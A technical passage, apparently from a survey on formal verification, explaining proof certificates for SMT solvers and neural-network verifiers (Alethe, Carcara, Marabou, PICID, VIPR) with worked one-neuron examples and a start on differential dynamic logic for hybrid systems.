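(step t1 (cl (not (> x 0.0)) (= r x))
   :rule ite2 :premises (h4))
(step t2 (cl (not (> x 2.0))
             (not (< (- x e) 0.5))
             (not (= e (+ (- x (* 0.5 r)) 0.5)))
             (not (= r x)))
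   :rule la_generic :args (1.0 2.0 (- 2.0) 1.0))
(step t3 (cl (not (= r x)))
   :rule resolution :premises (t2 h1 h2 h3))
(step t4 (cl (not (> x 0.0)))
   :rule resolution :premises (t1 t3))
(step t5 (cl (not (> x 2.0)) (> x 0.0))
   :rule la_generic :args (1.0 1.0))
(step t6 (cl (> x 0.0))
   :rule resolution :premises (t5 h1))
(step t7 (cl)
   :rule resolution :premises (t4 t6))
```

The first four lines repeat the four constraints. Steps `t1` to `t4` then rule out the active case. `t1` states that an active neuron outputs $x$. `t2` states that the first three constraints and $r = x$ cannot all be true. To check it, the checker negates the four members, rearranges them and multiplies them by 1, 2, −2 and 1, which gives

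$$x > 2, \qquad 2e - 2x > -1, \qquad -2e + 2x - r = -1, \qquad r - x = 0.$$

The left sides and the right sides each add up to 0, which leaves $0 > 0$. The coefficients are the same as in the LFSC term. `t3` removes the three assumed constraints, so only "$r = x$ is false" remains. `t4` combines this with `t1` to show that the neuron is not active.

In the inactive case, `t5` states that $x > 2$ implies $x > 0$. Its negation consists of $x > 2$ and $-x \ge 0$, which add up to $0 \ge 2$. `t6` combines `t5` with the first assumption to obtain $x > 0$. This contradicts `t4`, so `t7` derives the empty clause.

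The proof never uses `ite1`, because $x \le 0$ contradicts $x > 2$ whatever the neuron outputs. The proof for the better certificate, $V_2(x) = \max(0, x-1.5)/2.5$, does need `ite1`. If no shock occurs, the next state is $x/2$, and the neuron in that copy of $V_2$ outputs $n = \max(0, x/2 - 1.5)$. When $x$ is between 2 and 3, this neuron is inactive and `ite1` gives $n = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the negated decrease condition then reduces to $x < 2$. When the neuron is active, `ite2` gives $n = x/2 - 1.5$, and the condition reduces to $x < 1.1$. Both bounds contradict $x > 2$, so two `la_generic` steps close these cases.

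### Coarse and fine steps

A solver could replace all four resolution steps in the proof with one:

```
(step t8 (cl) :rule resolution
   :premises (t5 h1 t1 t2 h1 h2 h3))
```

A resolution step in Alethe does not state which formula cancels at each link of the chain, so the checker has to work that out. According to the Alethe specification, checking such a step is NP-complete in theory, because the definition is broad enough to cover everything that veriT's existing code might produce. In practice most of these steps are simple, and a naive search can check them.

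Coarse steps, which leave out detail, make a solver easier to develop because it doesn't have to record every small inference. However, the checker has to do more work, and its code becomes more complicated. Fine steps, which include the detail, have the opposite effect. Alethe allows both, which probably helped solver teams adopt it.

Elaboration turns coarse steps into fine ones after the solver has finished. For the step above, it adds the cancelled formulas as arguments. The list begins with `(> x 2.0) false (> x 0.0) true`, where the second entry of each pair records whether the formula appears without a negation in the clause built so far. With this list, a checker can follow the chain without searching. In another example, from the manual for Carcara, a program that checks and elaborates Alethe proofs, a solver may derive $a = d$ from $a = b$, $c = d$ and $c = b$, in that order. Elaboration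 adds a step that turns $c = b$ into $b = c$, and reorders the equations as $a = b$, $b = c$, $c = d$.

Many solvers store $a = b$ and $b = a$ as the same object, so Alethe lets a step swap the two sides without recording the swap, even deep inside a large formula. When two formulas don't match exactly, the checker must compare them piece by piece to see whether they differ only by such swaps, which can take a lot of work. After elaboration, every swap is a separate step, so the checker can require an exact match.

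The coarsest arithmetic rule is `lia_generic`, for integers. It has the same form as `la_generic` but gives no coefficients, so the checker would have to solve the arithmetic problem again. Carcara does not check these steps, but it can send each one to cvc5 as a new problem and insert the proof that cvc5 returns. In a test on 261 proofs, this elaboration finished on 248 within 30 minutes, but 82 of those still contained `lia_generic` steps. The elaborated proofs also contained smaller gaps, where cvc5 had simplified a formula by a rule that Alethe lacked. A query about a ReLU network normally uses real numbers, so it avoids `lia_generic`.

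The elaborator stays outside the trusted core, because a checker examines its output afterwards.

### What Carcara checks

Alethe had no independent checker until Bruno Andreotti, Hanna Lachnitt and Haniel Barbosa published Carcara in 2023. Before that, solver developers had to test their proofs by loading them into a proof assistant. Carcara is written in Rust, uses exact arithmetic and has a separate checking procedure for each rule. There were 90 rules at the time, and Andreotti's slides give the number as over 100.

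Carcara gives one of three answers. "Valid" means it checked the whole proof and found no error. "Invalid" means it found an error, which it describes. "Holey" means the steps it checked are correct, but others are unproved or use a rule it doesn't support. Alethe has a rule called `hole` for unproved steps, and the specification forbids a checker to report a proof as valid if it contains one, even if the checker could confirm the step. Holes are as risky as the trust steps in cvc5's LFSC proofs, so the user of a "holey" proof has to look at what the holes assert.

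Carcara's developers tested it on 39,229 proofs from veriT. They had run veriT on every problem it supports in the standard SMT-LIB collection, with a limit of two minutes per problem. Almost 90% of the proofs were smaller than a megabyte, but the largest was 4.5 gigabytes. Checking was faster than solving for about 82% of them, and more than ten times faster for 4%. It was more than ten times slower in only 24 cases, each of which took less than 0.6 seconds.

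Carcara rejected 378 proofs, or about 1%. The faulty steps involved quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") and the simplification of nested "and" and "or" formulas. After a quick inspection, the developers thought that the conclusions of these steps were true and only veriT's justifications were wrong, so they found no case where veriT had given a wrong answer. Such flaws still matter, because a user can't tell them from real errors without redoing the work. The two-minute limit also means that the test doesn't cover problems that are hard for veriT.

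They also elaborated the accepted proofs by ordering chains of equations and making every swapped equation explicit. This made checking 6% faster, but the longer files took more time to read, so the total time hardly changed. This sort of elaboration gains little for a fast checker and is mainly useful for preparing proofs for slower systems.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that nobody has formally verified Carcara. They still trust it more than most network verifiers, including their own, because it is mature, uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than their verifier. An error in how Carcara checks a rule could make it accept a false claim, but only if a proof uses that rule. The one-neuron proof uses three rules besides `assume`, so a regulator who distrusted Carcara could write a second checker for just those three in a few hundred lines.

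### Replacing trust in Carcara with trust in a kernel

A proof assistant can also check an Alethe proof, which is called reconstruction. The proof assistant's kernel then replaces Carcara in the trusted core. Slides from the Topos Institute (2023) describe two methods. The proof assistant can replay each step as an inference of its own, or it can contain a model of the proof rules and a proof that the rules are correct.

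Isabelle/HOL replays Alethe proofs with a tactic that sends the negated goal to veriT, reads the proof and rebuilds every step through the kernel. A bug in the rebuilding code can make the replay fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The Farkas coefficients are valuable because Isabelle's own arithmetic automation is limited and might fail to find them. The tactic treats each Alethe step as a hint and may prove its conclusion in a different way. A successful replay therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the proof file follows the Alethe rules.

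The Rocq plugin SMTCoq takes the second approach. Its checker is a program written in Rocq's own language, with a Rocq proof that whatever it accepts is true. SMTCoq can also check LFSC proofs from CVC4. A translator first converts them into the veriT format, Alethe's predecessor, and the verified checker then examines the result. A translation error can make the checker reject a good proof, but it cannot make the checker accept a false claim.

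The third system, Lambdapi, is a proof assistant that builds on the same logical framework as LFSC.

Isac and colleagues report that, of the three, Isabelle/HOL can reconstruct Alethe proofs, while Rocq and Lambdapi support only a subset of the rules. These gaps can affect proofs about neural controllers. SMTCoq's *Defining proof certificates of unsatisfiability*, part of the documentation of its programming interface, lists the Alethe rules it supports. The list includes `lia_generic` (rule 12), the whole-number rule that Carcara skips, but omits `la_generic` (rule 11), which does all the arithmetic in the one-neuron proof above. That proof would therefore need changes before it could go through this interface. The Alethe specification mentions an effort to update SMTCoq.

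Reconstruction is also slower than checking with Carcara, and it can fail on large proofs or coarse steps. Elaboration helps with the coarse steps. For example, to deal with swapped equations, Isabelle has to rewrite both formulas into a standard form before comparing them, unless the proof has been elaborated.

### Rules in a document or rules in a file

An LFSC checker reads its rules from declarations in a signature. Alethe's rules are described in prose in the specification, and each checker's programmers implement them in code. This makes Alethe proofs shorter and easier to read. In the LFSC proof of the one-neuron query, turning $x > 2$ into a statement about a polynomial took five rule applications. An Alethe checker does this conversion internally when it checks a `la_generic` step, so the formula appears in the proof exactly as it does in the problem file.

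However, English text and mathematical notation can contain mistakes that no program detects. In one earlier revision of the Alethe rule list, the instruction for multiplying an inequality by its coefficient replaces the inequality sign with an equals sign. A checker that followed this literally would get $0 = 0$ instead of $0 > 0$ for the sum in step `t2` and reject a correct proof. The worked example that follows the instruction keeps the right sign, so a programmer can see the intended meaning. But two programmers may resolve a less obvious mistake differently, and their checkers would then disagree about the same file.

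The meaning of a rule can also change between versions of the specification. According to the Alethe release notes, one version moved a simplification from the rule `implies_simplify` to `bool_simplify`. An older proof that used `implies_simplify` for this simplification is invalid under the new version, even though its reasoning is sound. Anyone who archives a proof as safety evidence therefore needs to record which version of the specification it follows. An LFSC proof has the same problem if its signature is lost, but the signature is a file that can be stored with the proof.

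The Topos Institute slides list 5,500 lines of C++ for the LFSC checker, plus 2,000 lines of signatures, and 12,000 lines of Rust for Carcara. The Carcara figure includes the elaborator, which nobody has to trust. On these figures alone, the trusted cores differ only modestly in size. Who has read the rules matters more than this difference. Several solver and proof assistant teams work from Alethe's fixed list of rules, and each new implementation is another chance to notice a mistake. A new LFSC signature doesn't automatically get this scrutiny.

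The two designs have since become more alike. cvc5 simplifies formulas in so many small ways that writing a paragraph and a checking procedure for each would take far too long. Carcara can therefore read simplification rules from a separate file, written in a small language called RARE. For example, one rule equates "not (A implies B)" with "A and not B". Carcara checks only that a step is an instance of a rule, so a false rule would let false steps through. This makes the file part of the trusted core, like an LFSC signature.

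cvc5's support for Alethe is younger than veriT's. As of August 2025, the documentation of cvc5 called the format experimental. Users had to enable it explicitly and switch off the solver's simplification stage, which could make hard problems slower to solve. Eunoia, the successor to LFSC, is a separate format from the same team.

### What the rules cannot express

Alethe's established rules cover propositional logic, quantifiers, linear arithmetic over integers and real numbers, and functions about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. These rules are enough for any ReLU network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, and Isac and colleagues use Alethe for such networks. An extension to bit-vectors, which would help with controllers that run on fixed-length binary numbers, was planned in 2021.

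Alethe lacks nonlinear arithmetic. A proof may contain the product $x \cdot x$, but `la_generic` treats it as an unknown quantity and can't use the fact that a square is never negative. The sum-of-squares identity for the one-neuron controller therefore has no direct counterpart in Alethe, although a few lines of algebra can check it. The car controller has the same problem. The safety proof based on $h$ assumes that the network satisfies $f(p,v) \le -B$ wherever $p > v^2/2B$, a region with a curved boundary. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a car with room to spare need not brake fully yet. An engineer can cover the region with polygons and prove the bound on each, but must then prove outside Alethe that the polygons leave no gap.

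Alethe also has no rules for transcendental functions such as the exponential, which smooth networks use in place of ReLU. A common workaround is to enclose the function between straight lines and add those bounds to the problem file as assertions. The proof then assumes these bounds. If one of them is wrong, the checker will still accept the proof, so the bounds become part of the trusted base.

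Probabilities also have to be encoded in the problem file. For the one-neuron system, an engineer can write the weighted sum of $V_2$ over the two possible next states in SMT-LIB, but nothing in the file identifies it as an average over a random shock. If the engineer typed 0.09 instead of 0.9 for the probability of no shock, the solver could produce a valid proof about the wrong sum. An LFSC author could add a rule for computing such averages to a signature, but adding one to Alethe would require a new paragraph in the specification and new code in every checker.

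## Certificates for the neural network inside the controller

The Alethe refutation of the one-neuron query took only seven short steps, but general SMT solvers can't refute queries about networks of a useful size. Isac and colleagues ran cvc5 on the ACAS Xu queries, whose networks have 300 neurons, and it solved none within two hours. Engineers therefore use specialised network verifiers, most of which return UNSAT without any evidence.

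Even the best of these verifiers sometimes return wrong answers, according to Isac and colleagues, who cite the 2024 report of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Some errors come from floating-point arithmetic, which verifiers use because it is fast, and others come from ordinary bugs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, say that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and mention several reports of verifiers that declared a network safe when it was not.

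### Marabou's proof trees

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou to produce a certificate for each UNSAT answer. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could do this. Marabou combines the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, with case splits on whether ReLU neurons are active or inactive.

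A Marabou query consists of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and the ReLU constraints. To show that the linear part has no solution, Marabou gives a vector with one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation, written with zero on the right, by its multiplier and adds the results. The left side of the sum must be zero for any solution, so the checker computes the largest value it can take within the bounds. If that value is negative, there is no solution. The multipliers are Farkas coefficients, but the vector leaves out those for the bounds because the checker can work them out.

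The better certificate for the one-neuron controller, $V_2(x) = \max(0, x-1.5)/2.5$, gives a small example. Let $b = x/2 - 1.5$ be the input to the neuron in $V_2$ after a step without a shock, and let $n = \max(0,b)$ be its output. All other neurons in the query are active whenever $x$ is between 2 and 10, so the expected decrease simplifies to

$$V_2(x) - \mathbb{E}[V_2(x')] = \frac{10 + 19b - 9n}{25}.$$

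At $x = 2$ this is exactly 0.02. Marabou's bounds cannot be strict, so a query for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ would return $x=2$ as a false counterexample. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ there is some room, and the negated condition becomes $s \le -9.75$, where $s = 19b - 9n$. Marabou also adds a variable $a = n - b$ for the neuron, which is never negative. The two equations are

$$19b - 9n - s = 0, \qquad n - b - a = 0,$$

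with the bounds $-0.5 \le b \le 3.5$, $0 \le n \le 3.5$ and $0 \le a \le 4$.

No vector can refute this query without a split. If one ignores the ReLU constraint, $b = -0.5$ and $n = 0.1$ satisfy everything else. Marabou can split on the neuron's regime, which produces a tree with two leaves:

| Leaf | New bounds | Vector | Sum of the equations | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $b \le 0$, $n \le 0$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $s - 19b + 9n$ | $-9.75 + 9.5 + 0 = -0.25$ |
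| Active | $b \ge 0$, $a \le 0$ | $(-1, -9)$ | $s - 10b + 9a$ | $-9.75 + 0 + 0 = -9.75$ |

Both values are negative, so neither leaf has a solution. The checker also confirms that the two leaves cover both regimes of the same neuron. In a larger proof, each leaf inherits the bounds from every split above it.

Marabou can sometimes avoid a split by tightening bounds. The first equation gives $19b = s + 9n \le -9.75 + 31.5$, so $b \le 1.15$. Because $n = \max(0,b)$, it follows that $n \le 1.15$. Putting this bound back into the equation gives $b \le 0.04$, and therefore $n \le 0.04$. A third round makes $b$ negative, so the neuron is inactive and $n \le 0$. The vector $(-1,0)$ now refutes the query at the root of the tree. The certificate records each round as a lemma that contains both a vector proving the bound on $b$ and the ReLU rule that turns that bound into a bound on $n$.

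Marabou builds the vectors during the search. For each variable, it stores which combination of equations produced the current upper bound and which produced the current lower bound, and it updates these records when a bound tightens. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the difference between the two records is the refutation. In tests on ACAS Xu, keeping these records added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query.

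The exact value of the sum matters when a condition only just holds or fails. Suppose an engineer asks for $\varepsilon = 0.0200001$, which is slightly too large. The state $x = 2$ is then a true counterexample, and the largest value of the sum in the inactive leaf is $+0.0000025$. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 9.5 are about 0.000001 apart, so a few rounding errors could make the sum negative. A verifier could then wrongly answer UNSAT, but a checker with exact arithmetic would reject the vector.

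### The size of the proofs

If every path through the tree splits on $k$ neurons, the tree has $2^k$ leaves, or about a million for $k = 20$. Heuristics and lemmas often keep it much smaller, but some queries probably have no short proof. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so if every UNSAT answer had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This applies to any format that an efficient checker can read, including Marabou's trees, LFSC and Alethe.

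Many practical proofs are also longer than necessary. A verifier tightens bounds before it is clear which will be useful, so it records lemmas that the refutation never uses. If Marabou derived $b \le 1.15$ in the example and then split anyway, neither leaf would need the lemma. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that starts from the refutation of each leaf, traces which lemmas it depends on and deletes the rest. It then looks for dependencies that the remaining steps don't need. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The minimiser stays outside the trusted core, because if it deletes too much, the checker rejects the proof.

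### A checker with its own proof

The first checker for Marabou's certificates was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so users had to trust its code and its rounding. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra works with exact numbers, and its prover can reason directly about the checker's code instead of a separate mathematical model that might differ from it.

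The program walks through the tree from the root. At each node it applies the new bounds from the split, checks the lemmas, and confirms that the children represent the two regimes of one ReLU neuron. At each leaf it computes the sum described above and tests whether its largest possible value is negative.

Desmartin and colleagues proved that when the program accepts a leaf's vector, the constraints at that leaf have no solution. They also proved that the splits it accepts cover every case, and that its eight rules for deriving bounds on ReLU neurons are correct. In the 2024 version, they left for future work the theorem that would combine these results into a guarantee about whole trees. Isac and colleagues, citing the 2025 version, describe the program as the only formally verified checker for network proofs they know of.

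Exactness and verifiability make the checker much slower. On 90 queries, the C++ checker averaged 0.05 seconds and the Imandra checker 106 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier prototype that was about 150 times slower than the C++ program on ACAS Xu proofs but finished every example in under 40 minutes.

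The program is slow partly because of how it stores vectors. Most entries in a network's equations are zero, so storing only the nonzero ones in a search tree is faster. But proofs about plain lists are easier, so Desmartin and colleagues verified the version that uses lists. The prototype could also accept lemmas without checking them, which saves time but leaves the lemmas as assumptions.

A regulator who checks a certificate once can easily wait 106 seconds. Network size is a greater obstacle. Isac and colleagues point out that the Imandra checker doesn't support basic optimisations that network verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. They excluded the Imandra-compatible version of Marabou from their comparison because it was too slow to be competitive. The trusted base still includes Imandra's own prover, its translation of the program into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler.

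### PICID: a network verifier that writes Alethe

Isac and colleagues' verifier, PICID, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. It represents each neuron's regime as a true/false variable. CaDiCaL assigns regimes to some of the neurons, and Marabou adds the corresponding bounds and looks for a contradiction. If Marabou finds one, PICID identifies which of these assignments the refutation used and returns a clause that forbids that combination. The search ends with UNSAT when CaDiCaL derives the empty clause.

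These clauses can save the solver a lot of work. If a refutation used the regimes of only three neurons, its clause rules out one eighth of all combinations, however many neurons the network has. Without the clause, the solver might refute the same three choices repeatedly in different branches. In the $V_2$ example, refuting the inactive leaf gives the clause "the neuron is active", and refuting the active leaf gives "the neuron is inactive". One resolution step derives the empty clause from these two.

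PICID writes the whole argument in Alethe. It turns each of Marabou's vectors into a `la_generic` step. This rule requires coefficients for the bounds as well as the equations, so PICID calculates those for the bounds. For the inactive leaf, they are 19 for $b \ge -0.5$, 9 for $n \le 0$ and 1 for $s \le -9.75$. PICID uses exact arithmetic for this conversion, although the rest of Marabou uses floating-point numbers. CaDiCaL writes its proof in the LRAT format, and PICID turns each step into an Alethe resolution step. Carcara can then check the complete file.

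Marabou tests each vector before PICID writes it down. If the test fails, probably because of a rounding error, PICID writes a `hole` step for that case. A numerically stable solver can later try to supply the missing proof, but it may find that the case has a solution.

PICID can also divide a query among several processes. Each solves its own part and writes to a shared proof file, and one process adds the final steps that combine the parts.

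### How many of the proofs pass

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of queries from VNN-COMP. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST, and 30 minutes for the other two. The following results are for parallel solving on 16 processor cores:

| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
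|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 180 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE (safe control) | 64–198 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 128 | 1,080 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 540 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid. That percentage counts only the proofs that PICID wrote and Carcara finished checking, 527 of 532 in this table. The valid proofs cover 88% of all 598 UNSAT answers. PICID wrote no proof for 54 queries because it solved them during preprocessing, the simplification stage before the search.

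Without parallel solving, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou with Alethe output on UNSAT queries, and with parallel solving it was 4 to 10.2 times faster. Writing Alethe instead of Marabou's own proof format multiplied Marabou's verification time by 1.18 to 1.6 on UNSAT queries, so PICID's faster search more than makes up for the slowdown. SAT queries took up to twice as long, even though the program deletes the proof when it finds a counterexample.

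However, proofs from parallel solving take longer to check. Carcara needed 1,014 seconds on average for the ACAS Xu proofs from parallel runs and 503 seconds for those from ordinary runs. This is partly because the parallel runs solved more queries, but even on the queries that every method solved, checking took 288 seconds instead of 114. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel processes derive the same facts independently, because they cannot yet share clauses and proofs.

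### CERSYVE: networks that are certificates themselves

The weakest results come from CERSYVE, the benchmark most relevant to control. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduced it with nine common safe-control tasks. The networks to verify are Hamilton–Jacobi value functions. For each starting state, such a function describes how close the system will come to violating its safety limits, or how badly it will violate them, under the best possible control. Its value therefore shows whether the system can stay safe when it starts from that state.

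These networks are therefore certificate functions, like $h$ in the car example or $V$ in a RASM. An UNSAT answer means that the function meets one of the conditions for a valid certificate. If the answer is wrong, the certificate may classify a state as safe even though the system cannot avoid an accident from there.

Only six of PICID's ten UNSAT answers on this benchmark came with a fully valid proof. Two proofs had holes, and Carcara rejected another two. No other tool in the comparison confirmed the UNSAT answers for the two queries with rejected proofs. On another query, PICID wrongly answered UNSAT, while Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in PICID's proof for that query marked the cases where the error could have happened.

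The certificates worked as intended, since Carcara accepted no proof of a false claim. Without them, an engineer would have seen ten identical UNSAT answers. But an engineer who needs a certified controller still lacks complete proofs for four of the ten obligations.

Isac and colleagues attribute these failures to numerical instability. Certificate functions may be especially prone to it because their conditions often hold by a narrow margin. CERSYVE's training method looks for counterexamples and corrects the network until the verifier finds no more, so there is no obvious reason for the resulting margin to be wide. Requiring a larger margin during training, as the $V_2$ example did by lowering $\varepsilon$, might make the proofs more robust.

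In this benchmark, CERSYVE models the physical system with another neural network, trained to imitate the true dynamics. Even a valid proof does not account for the error in this imitation. The CERSYVE paper acknowledges the omission and says that real applications need to include the error.

### Faster verification with less detailed proofs

NeuralSAT also combines case splits with clause learning. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), it can jump back past decisions that played no part in a contradiction and restart its search, as SAT solvers do. It uses approximations that bound the output of many neurons at once, which make it much faster than PICID but are hard to justify step by step.

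NeuralSAT proved 135 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT, in an average of 76 seconds each, while PICID proved 110. Only 58 of NeuralSAT's answers had a proof that passed its check. For another 22, the check ran out of time or memory, and the remaining 55 had no proof.

Duong and colleagues designed a separate proof language and checker for NeuralSAT. According to Isac and colleagues, the proofs omit many details, so the checker must repeatedly call a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Checking took 2,816 seconds on average, about 37 times longer than verification. On the queries that all methods solved, NeuralSAT's average verification and checking times total 13 minutes, while PICID's total less than 6 minutes without parallel solving.

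The checker's MILP solver also uses floating-point numbers, so it can make the same sort of error as the verifier. Its check is still useful because a bug in NeuralSAT's search is unlikely to also affect the MILP solver. But the checker doesn't satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, because a full MILP solver is large.

This comparison is limited because Isac and colleagues developed PICID themselves and, for technical reasons, could generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one of the four benchmarks. It still illustrates that the fastest verifier does not always produce a checked answer soonest.

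### Certificates from integer programming

MILP solvers can produce their own certificates. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) introduced a format for them called VIPR. A VIPR file is a list of linear constraints, in which each new constraint must follow from earlier ones. The main rule adds multiples of earlier constraints. Another rule rounds the constant to tighten a constraint when all its variables and coefficients are whole numbers. For example, $k \le 2.7$ becomes $k \le 2$, and $k \ge 2.3$ becomes $k \ge 3$.

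Branch-and-bound solvers split a problem into cases, such as $\delta \le 0$ and $\delta \ge 1$ for a whole number $\delta$. VIPR records each case as an assumption and tracks which later constraints depend on it. If both cases lead to the same conclusion, another rule removes the two assumptions. This turns the tree of cases into a flat list that a checker can work through with exact fractions.

To use such a solver for a ReLU network, one adds a variable $\delta$ for each neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For the neuron in the $V_2$ example, the constraints are $n \ge 0$, $n \ge b$ and

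$$n \le 3.5\,\delta, \qquad n \le b + 0.5\,(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first of these forces $n$ to be zero, and if $\delta = 1$, the second forces $n$ to equal $b$. Adding the first to seven times the second makes $\delta$ cancel and gives

$$n \le \tfrac{7}{8}\,(b + 0.5).$$

Substituting this into the negated decrease condition, $19b - 9n \le -9.75$, gives $b \le -0.522$, which contradicts $b \ge -0.5$, so this certificate needs no split. Marabou's equations required either a split or three rounds of tightening because they describe the neuron less precisely.

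Such an exact certificate would remove the floating-point solver from NeuralSAT's trusted base. The solver would have to record every derivation, including any cuts (extra constraints that speed up the search), with numbers exact enough for the checker to accept. None of the verifiers in Isac and colleagues' comparison writes VIPR files.

### Certifying the bounds of fast verifiers

The line $n = \frac78(b+0.5)$ is also the standard upper bound on a ReLU neuron in bound propagation, the technique behind many of the fastest verifiers. These verifiers bound each neuron above and below by a line, then combine the lines layer by layer into linear bounds on the network's output, often without splitting into cases.

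Certifying the line for a single neuron is easy. If the neuron is inactive, $n = 0$ and the line is at or above zero because $b \ge -0.5$. If it is active, $n = b$ and the line is at or above $b$ because $b \le 3.5$. Alethe could express this with the if-then-else rules and two `la_generic` steps. A proof for a whole network would also have to show how the lines combine in each layer. A verifier that computes the slopes in floating-point arithmetic may also place a line slightly too low. PICID does not use these methods, and Isac and colleagues consider them inherently difficult to prove. They leave support for such incomplete methods, which can fail to settle a query, to future work.

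*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) uses abstraction to produce proofs that a neural network has a given property. An abstraction replaces the network with a simpler one, built so that any property proved for the simpler network also holds for the original. The method produces one proof that the simpler network has the property and another that the replacement is sound. An existing verifier such as Marabou can supply the proof about the simpler network. The paper proposes a method for generating the soundness proof, which it describes as the first of its kind. Its authors call the work preliminary.

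Another approach is to prove the bounding method correct once, so that individual answers need no certificate. Isac and colleagues mention a project that does this for verifiers whose rules are written in a special-purpose language. Such a proof covers every network, but it assumes more about the verifier's internals. For example, if the proof covers only the mathematical rules, a mistake in the compiled program could still produce a false bound. Isac and colleagues also cite a formally verified program that certifies robustness from Lipschitz constants, but it handles only robustness and can fail to certify a network that is robust.

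The Rocq-NN-Roll prover by Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger (2026) is a whole verifier implemented and proved correct inside the proof assistant Rocq. It is designed for hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a network instead of describing a single run. One example is robustness everywhere, which compares the outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. According to Isac and colleagues, the prover can handle networks of only a few neurons. That would be enough for the one-neuron controller, but PICID produced valid proofs for networks of at least 512 neurons. For now, checking the output of a fast, untrusted verifier works for much larger networks than using a verifier that has itself been proved correct.

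### From the network file to the formula

Even a complete PICID proof does not cover the preprocessing of its inputs. An engineer supplies the network as an ONNX file, the usual exchange format for neural networks, and the query in VNN-LIB. PICID turns these into equations, bounds and ReLU constraints and writes them to an SMT-LIB file, and Carcara checks the proof against that file. If the preprocessing dropped an equation or swapped two weights, Carcara could accept a valid proof about a different network.

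The $V_2$ example contains a step of this kind. The query above has only one ReLU constraint because all other neurons are active for $x$ between 2 and 10. Marabou's certificate doesn't include the argument for this simplification. If the range had started at $x = 1$, the simplification would have been wrong, because the current-state copy of $V_2$ is inactive below 1.5, but the vectors for the two leaves would still have passed their check.

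Isac and colleagues plan to produce proofs for preprocessing, and note that SMT solvers also had difficulty producing them. Until such proofs exist, a second team could write its own translation from the network file to the constraints and compare the two results. Kind 2's developers did something similar when they compared their translation of Lustre programs with JKind's.

Any such comparison needs an agreed meaning for the input files, which Cordeiro and colleagues found was missing. VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool read it correctly. ONNX has the same problem. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence that doesn't define the calculation.

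*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) supplies definitions that the query language lacked, including a type system and a formal semantics. Its developers wrote the standard in Agda to ensure it is consistent. A tool developer can now state precisely what it means to translate a VNN-LIB query correctly, and could try to prove in a proof assistant that a translation is correct. The meaning of the network itself still depends on ONNX, where a working group has begun to define a version for safety-related systems.

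## Differential dynamic logic: proofs about hybrid systems

Network verifiers prove facts about a network's inputs and outputs. Whether two cars collide also depends on how they move between one output and the next. In Komendantskaya's division of the claim about the car, the third lemma covers this motion: any controller with a certain physical property keeps the whole system safe. The car is a hybrid system because its controller makes discrete decisions, and between them the car moves continuously according to differential equations. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proofs about such systems. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives a short account of the logic and its tools.

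### Programs that contain differential equations

In dL, one describes the system as a hybrid program, built from a few constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | set $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | set $x$ to any real number |
| $?Q$ | continue only if $Q$ is true |
| $x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q$ | follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true |
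| $\alpha;\beta$ | run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeat $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |

The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ is true after at least one run.

For the car, with gap $p$ and rate of change $v$, suppose the controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds and either brakes or coasts. The safety claim is

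$$2Bp > v^2 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(\text{ctrl};\ c := 0;\ \{p' = v,\ v' = -a,\ c' = 1\ \&\ c \le T\}\big)^*\big]\; p > 0,$$

where $B$ and $T$ are positive, $c$ is a clock, and ctrl stands for

$$a := -B \;\cup\; \big(a := 0;\ ?\,2B(p + Tv) > v^2\big).$$

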